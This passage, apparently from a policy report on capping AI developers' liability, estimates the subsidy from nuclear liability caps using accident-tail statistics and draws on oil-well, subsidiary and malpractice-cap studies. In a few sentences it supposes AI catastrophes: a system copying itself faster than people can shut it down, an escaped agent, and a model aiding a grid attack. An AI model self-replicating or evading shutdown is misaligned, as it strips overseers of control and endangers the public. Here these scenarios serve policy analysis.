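| Damage in the worst case | Subsidy per reactor-year, if its probability is 1 in a million | If its probability is 1 in 100,000 |
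|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.7 million | C$1.4 million |
| C$10 billion | C$14.7 million | C$16.3 million |
| C$100 billion | C$164 million | C$208 million |

Making the worst accident ten times as expensive multiplies the subsidy by at least 11, while making it ten times as likely adds only 11% in the C$10 billion row and 27% in the C$100 billion row.

That result is strange, because a C$100 billion accident with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year adds only C$100,000 a year to expected damage, a tiny part of the C$164 million. Nearly all the rest must come from accidents between C$75 million and C$100 billion, where the method has no data. The results are close to those from charging the same rate for every dollar of damage up to the worst case as for the first C$75 million. That would be right only if almost every accident that passed C$75 million reached the worst case.

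An exact solution also depends on the tail, but in a more reasonable way. In the American example, suppose the probability of an accident above $10 billion is 8 in a million instead of 8 in 10 million. Engineers could easily be wrong by that factor of ten about such a rare event. The premium stays the same, so smaller accidents must become less frequent, and the tail index falls from 1.24 to 0.92. Expected damage is then infinite unless the calculation has a maximum. With a maximum of $1 trillion, expected damage above the old $560 million limit rises from $56,000 to $650,000 per reactor-year.

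### An estimate from engineering studies

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used an approach closer to the scenario method than to curve fitting. It took the probabilities of fatal accidents from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the damage from a model of a radioactive release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. With the cap then at about $10 billion, it estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

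The office gives both a cost and a frequency for only one accident, which would do $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years. That works out to $15,000 a year. The other $585,000 must come from accidents the office does not list, unless one of the numbers is wrong. The office warns against reading the result as a precise estimate, and notes that a subsidy ten times as large would still add only about 1% to the cost of the plant's electricity.

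| Estimate | Distribution of damage | Source of the tail | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Log-logistic | Premiums and one worst-case probability | $60 million with a $560 million limit; $22 million with a $7 billion limit |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Log-logistic, with the insurance terms corrected | The same | $13.3 million; $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Accident scenarios | Engineering studies of two plants | $0.6 million with a $10 billion limit |

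In *Regulation*, Heyes later called both his own figures and Dubin and Rothwell's "at best, unreliable", because the method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, which he thought was false. He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the bottom of that range is $40 million a year, three times his larger published figure.

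The same objection applies more strongly to AI. Much of the premium for catastrophe cover may be a charge for uncertainty, so anyone who fitted a curve to those premiums would be treating insurers' uncertainty as evidence about accidents.

Investors may also care about more than expected cost. A vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that the utility would not have built its Point Lepreau reactor without Canada's cap. Yet $600,000 a year seems too little to make a company abandon a plant. The company may have thought the risk was much larger, or it may have given the chance of ruin more weight than an average does. Either way, the cap seems to have affected whether the company built the reactor, which is an effect on activity rather than care.

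### What the accident record implies

By 2014 the nuclear industry had had enough accidents for statisticians to estimate the tail of the cost distribution directly. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at power stations and in the mines, factories and transport that supply them. Their cost for each accident included property damage, cleanup, lost output and other costs, plus $6 million per death. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they found a tail index of about 0.55 and a rate of two or three accidents per thousand reactor-years. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

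The next table applies the Pareto formula to these numbers, using a rate of 2.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years, a minimum loss of $20 million and the current $16.3 billion cap. It counts any loss above $1.66 trillion, ten times the cost of Fukushima, as $1.66 trillion, and varies only the tail index.

| Tail index (α) | Expected damage above the cap, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3,200 |
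| 1 | $230,000 |
| 0.6 | $9.8 million |
| 0.55 | $16 million |
| 0.5 | $26 million |

Accidents are equally frequent in every row, but the value of the cap varies by a factor of 8,000. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $600,000 would fit an index slightly below 1. An index of 0.55 gives $16 million, which is not far below Dubin and Rothwell's lower estimate of $22 million, although that estimate used a cap less than half as high as today's. The $16 million falls to $4.2 million if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and rises to $49 million if the maximum is a hundred times Fukushima's cost.

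The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gives almost the same index, 0.5 to 0.6, but other results changed considerably. The 2015 version put the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at about two and a half times that of all the other accidents, and the 2017 version put it at nearly five times. The 2015 version gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The 2017 version lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years.

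Even an index of 0.55 may not describe the largest accidents. The 2015 version estimated an index of 0.4 for accidents above $1.1 billion, though from only five of them. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings", disasters that run out of control and grow larger than the rest of the curve predicts. In their radiation data, four releases were far larger than a curve fitted to the smaller ones implied. If AI accidents had a similar threshold, perhaps the point where a system can copy itself faster than people can shut it down, a curve fitted to ordinary incidents would not reveal it.

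The nuclear record also suggests that an industry can become safer in most years without becoming safer against catastrophe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. Some of the fall in the median may have occurred only because companies began reporting more small accidents. The heavier tail fits the earlier finding that a cap most weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, but it is poor evidence for that finding because the accidents happened in many countries under different laws, and the American cap was already more than 20 years old when the change occurred.

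Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, had more data because they studied precursors, the faults and near misses that can lead to an accident. They again found a Pareto distribution with a separate group of runaway events at the top. AI developers could build a similar record from failed containment tests and attacks stopped in time, although a regulator would probably have to make them share it.

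### Total damage and liability

The table overstates the subsidy in one respect, because Wheatley and colleagues count all damage, while the cap applies only to damage to the public. For example, they put the cost of Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, less than 3% of that. Most of the loss was the plant owner's own, which no liability cap could have reduced.

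At Fukushima, by contrast, damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is over half of Wheatley and colleagues' total. These two accidents, in two legal systems, are weak evidence that the public's share of damage grows as accidents get larger. If it does, legal liability would have a heavier tail than total damage. This is the opposite of the earlier case, in which courts become less likely to hold a developer liable as harm grows.

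Nuclear power also differs from AI in that a careless reactor owner risks losing a plant worth billions of dollars, whatever the law says about damages. An AI developer still has its model, undamaged, after the model helps someone attack a power grid. The developer may lose customers or permission to sell the model, but those losses depend on how other people react. Liability therefore has to provide more of the incentive to be careful in AI than in nuclear power, and a cap of the same size could do more harm.

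### Sharing the bill among competitors

The tail estimate also shows how little of an accident's cost falls on the owner that causes it. Suppose a company has one reactor and $20 billion of collectible assets. For simplicity, assume that all damage is to the public and that the tail index is 0.55.

| Rule | Owner's average cost per accident | Share of liability removed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $971 million | 0% |
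| Owner pays up to $16.3 billion by itself | $882 million | 9% |
| Price-Anderson, if premiums fully reflect care | $172 million | 82% |
| Price-Anderson, if premiums ignore care | $8 million | 99% |

The cap itself removes 9% of the owner's expected liability, and the rule that makes other owners pay most of the damages removes far more. Shared liability for AI developers would need to avoid this larger reduction. Friedman's plan does so by requiring the developer that caused the disaster to use up its own assets before its competitors pay anything.

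Price-Anderson does give owners a reason to watch one another, since each would pay up to $166 million per reactor for somebody else's accident. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety practices. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's top executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the regulator. He credits the institute's influence to peer pressure, the fear that one accident would ruin the whole industry's reputation, and the constant threat of regulatory action, none of which requires a cap. Frontier developers share a reputation too, but they compete for the same customers much more directly than electric utilities do, and may be slower to let rivals inspect them.

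### Oil wells in Texas

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether a liability cap changes behaviour. Oil and gas wells provide better evidence because there are thousands of them, and many belong to small firms that can go bankrupt and leave others to deal with the pollution.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to study what happened when Texas made it harder to escape liability in this way. According to the American Economic Association, which published the paper, a 2001 law made drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay. Insurers based each firm's premium on its finances and safety record. In this report's terms, the law raised the payment limit for small firms and left it almost unchanged for large ones, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do.

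Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. Shavell's model predicts both the greater care and the lower activity, but a model of a single firm leaves out the shift of business from firms that cannot pay to firms that can.

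Premiums in Texas depended partly on safety records, so we can't infer from the result what insurance would do if premiums ignored care. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to be closer to that case. An oil insurer can look up a driller's past spills, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes for an insurer to check.

Among AI developers, small startups most resemble the Texas drillers, because compulsory insurance would raise their expected liability by a much larger proportion than a big developer's. An insurance requirement might therefore push work from startups to the largest companies, as it did in Texas. It is less clear whether this would make AI safer, because large drillers had better records than small ones, but the largest AI developers also build the most capable and possibly the most dangerous models.

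### Companies that can keep liability at a distance

Large corporations can also limit what they pay by putting a risky business in a subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some lower courts had already protected parents, so the decision changed the law in only part of the country. Toxic emissions rose at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with other subsidiaries. These subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control, not just produced more.

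This evidence is more relevant to the biggest AI developers than the Texas wells are, because the firms include large corporations with plenty of money. The decision lowered A by moving the parent's assets out of victims' reach, without making anybody poorer. But pollution is routine, unlike AI catastrophe, so a factory manager who cuts spending on filters knows roughly what will follow.

Firms close to bankruptcy have a similar reason to neglect future damages. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* compares places where a polluter could face high liability with places where it could not. The link between a firm's risk of default and its pollution is stronger where liability is high. This makes sense if managers expect the firm to fail before the bill arrives, because they gain more by ignoring a large bill than a small one. An AI company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might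 face the same temptation if its revenue stopped growing.

### Caps on medical malpractice damages

Hospitals offer the most direct test of a cap, because many American states limit what patients can recover for pain and suffering. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared states that adopted such caps in the early 2000s with states that did not. Injuries that good hospital care should prevent gradually became more common after the caps.

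The result suggests that a cap can reduce care even where professional ethics and regulators also protect the public. The effect could be similarly slow in AI. A developer is unlikely to dismiss its safety team as soon as a cap becomes law, but it might hire more slowly afterwards or leave an old monitoring system in place. A study of the first year could therefore miss a decline in care that is clear by the tenth.

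A malpractice cap applies to each patient, so a hospital's total liability still grows with the number of people it injures. Under a cap on total damages for one event, an AI developer's liability would stop growing once it reached the cap. Malpractice caps also affect common injuries that researchers can count. A $20 billion cap on AI damages would change payments only for disasters that have not yet happened, not for lawsuits over false statements or failed products.

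Researchers will therefore not learn what an AI cap does by comparing accidents before and after it, or not until it is too late to be useful. They would have to measure precautions directly, such as spending on containment, the time between training a model and releasing it, and how quickly a developer can shut down an escaped agent. They would also have only a handful of frontier developers to compare. A cap that applied in some countries or to some companies first would help, as the differences between American courts helped Akey and Appel.
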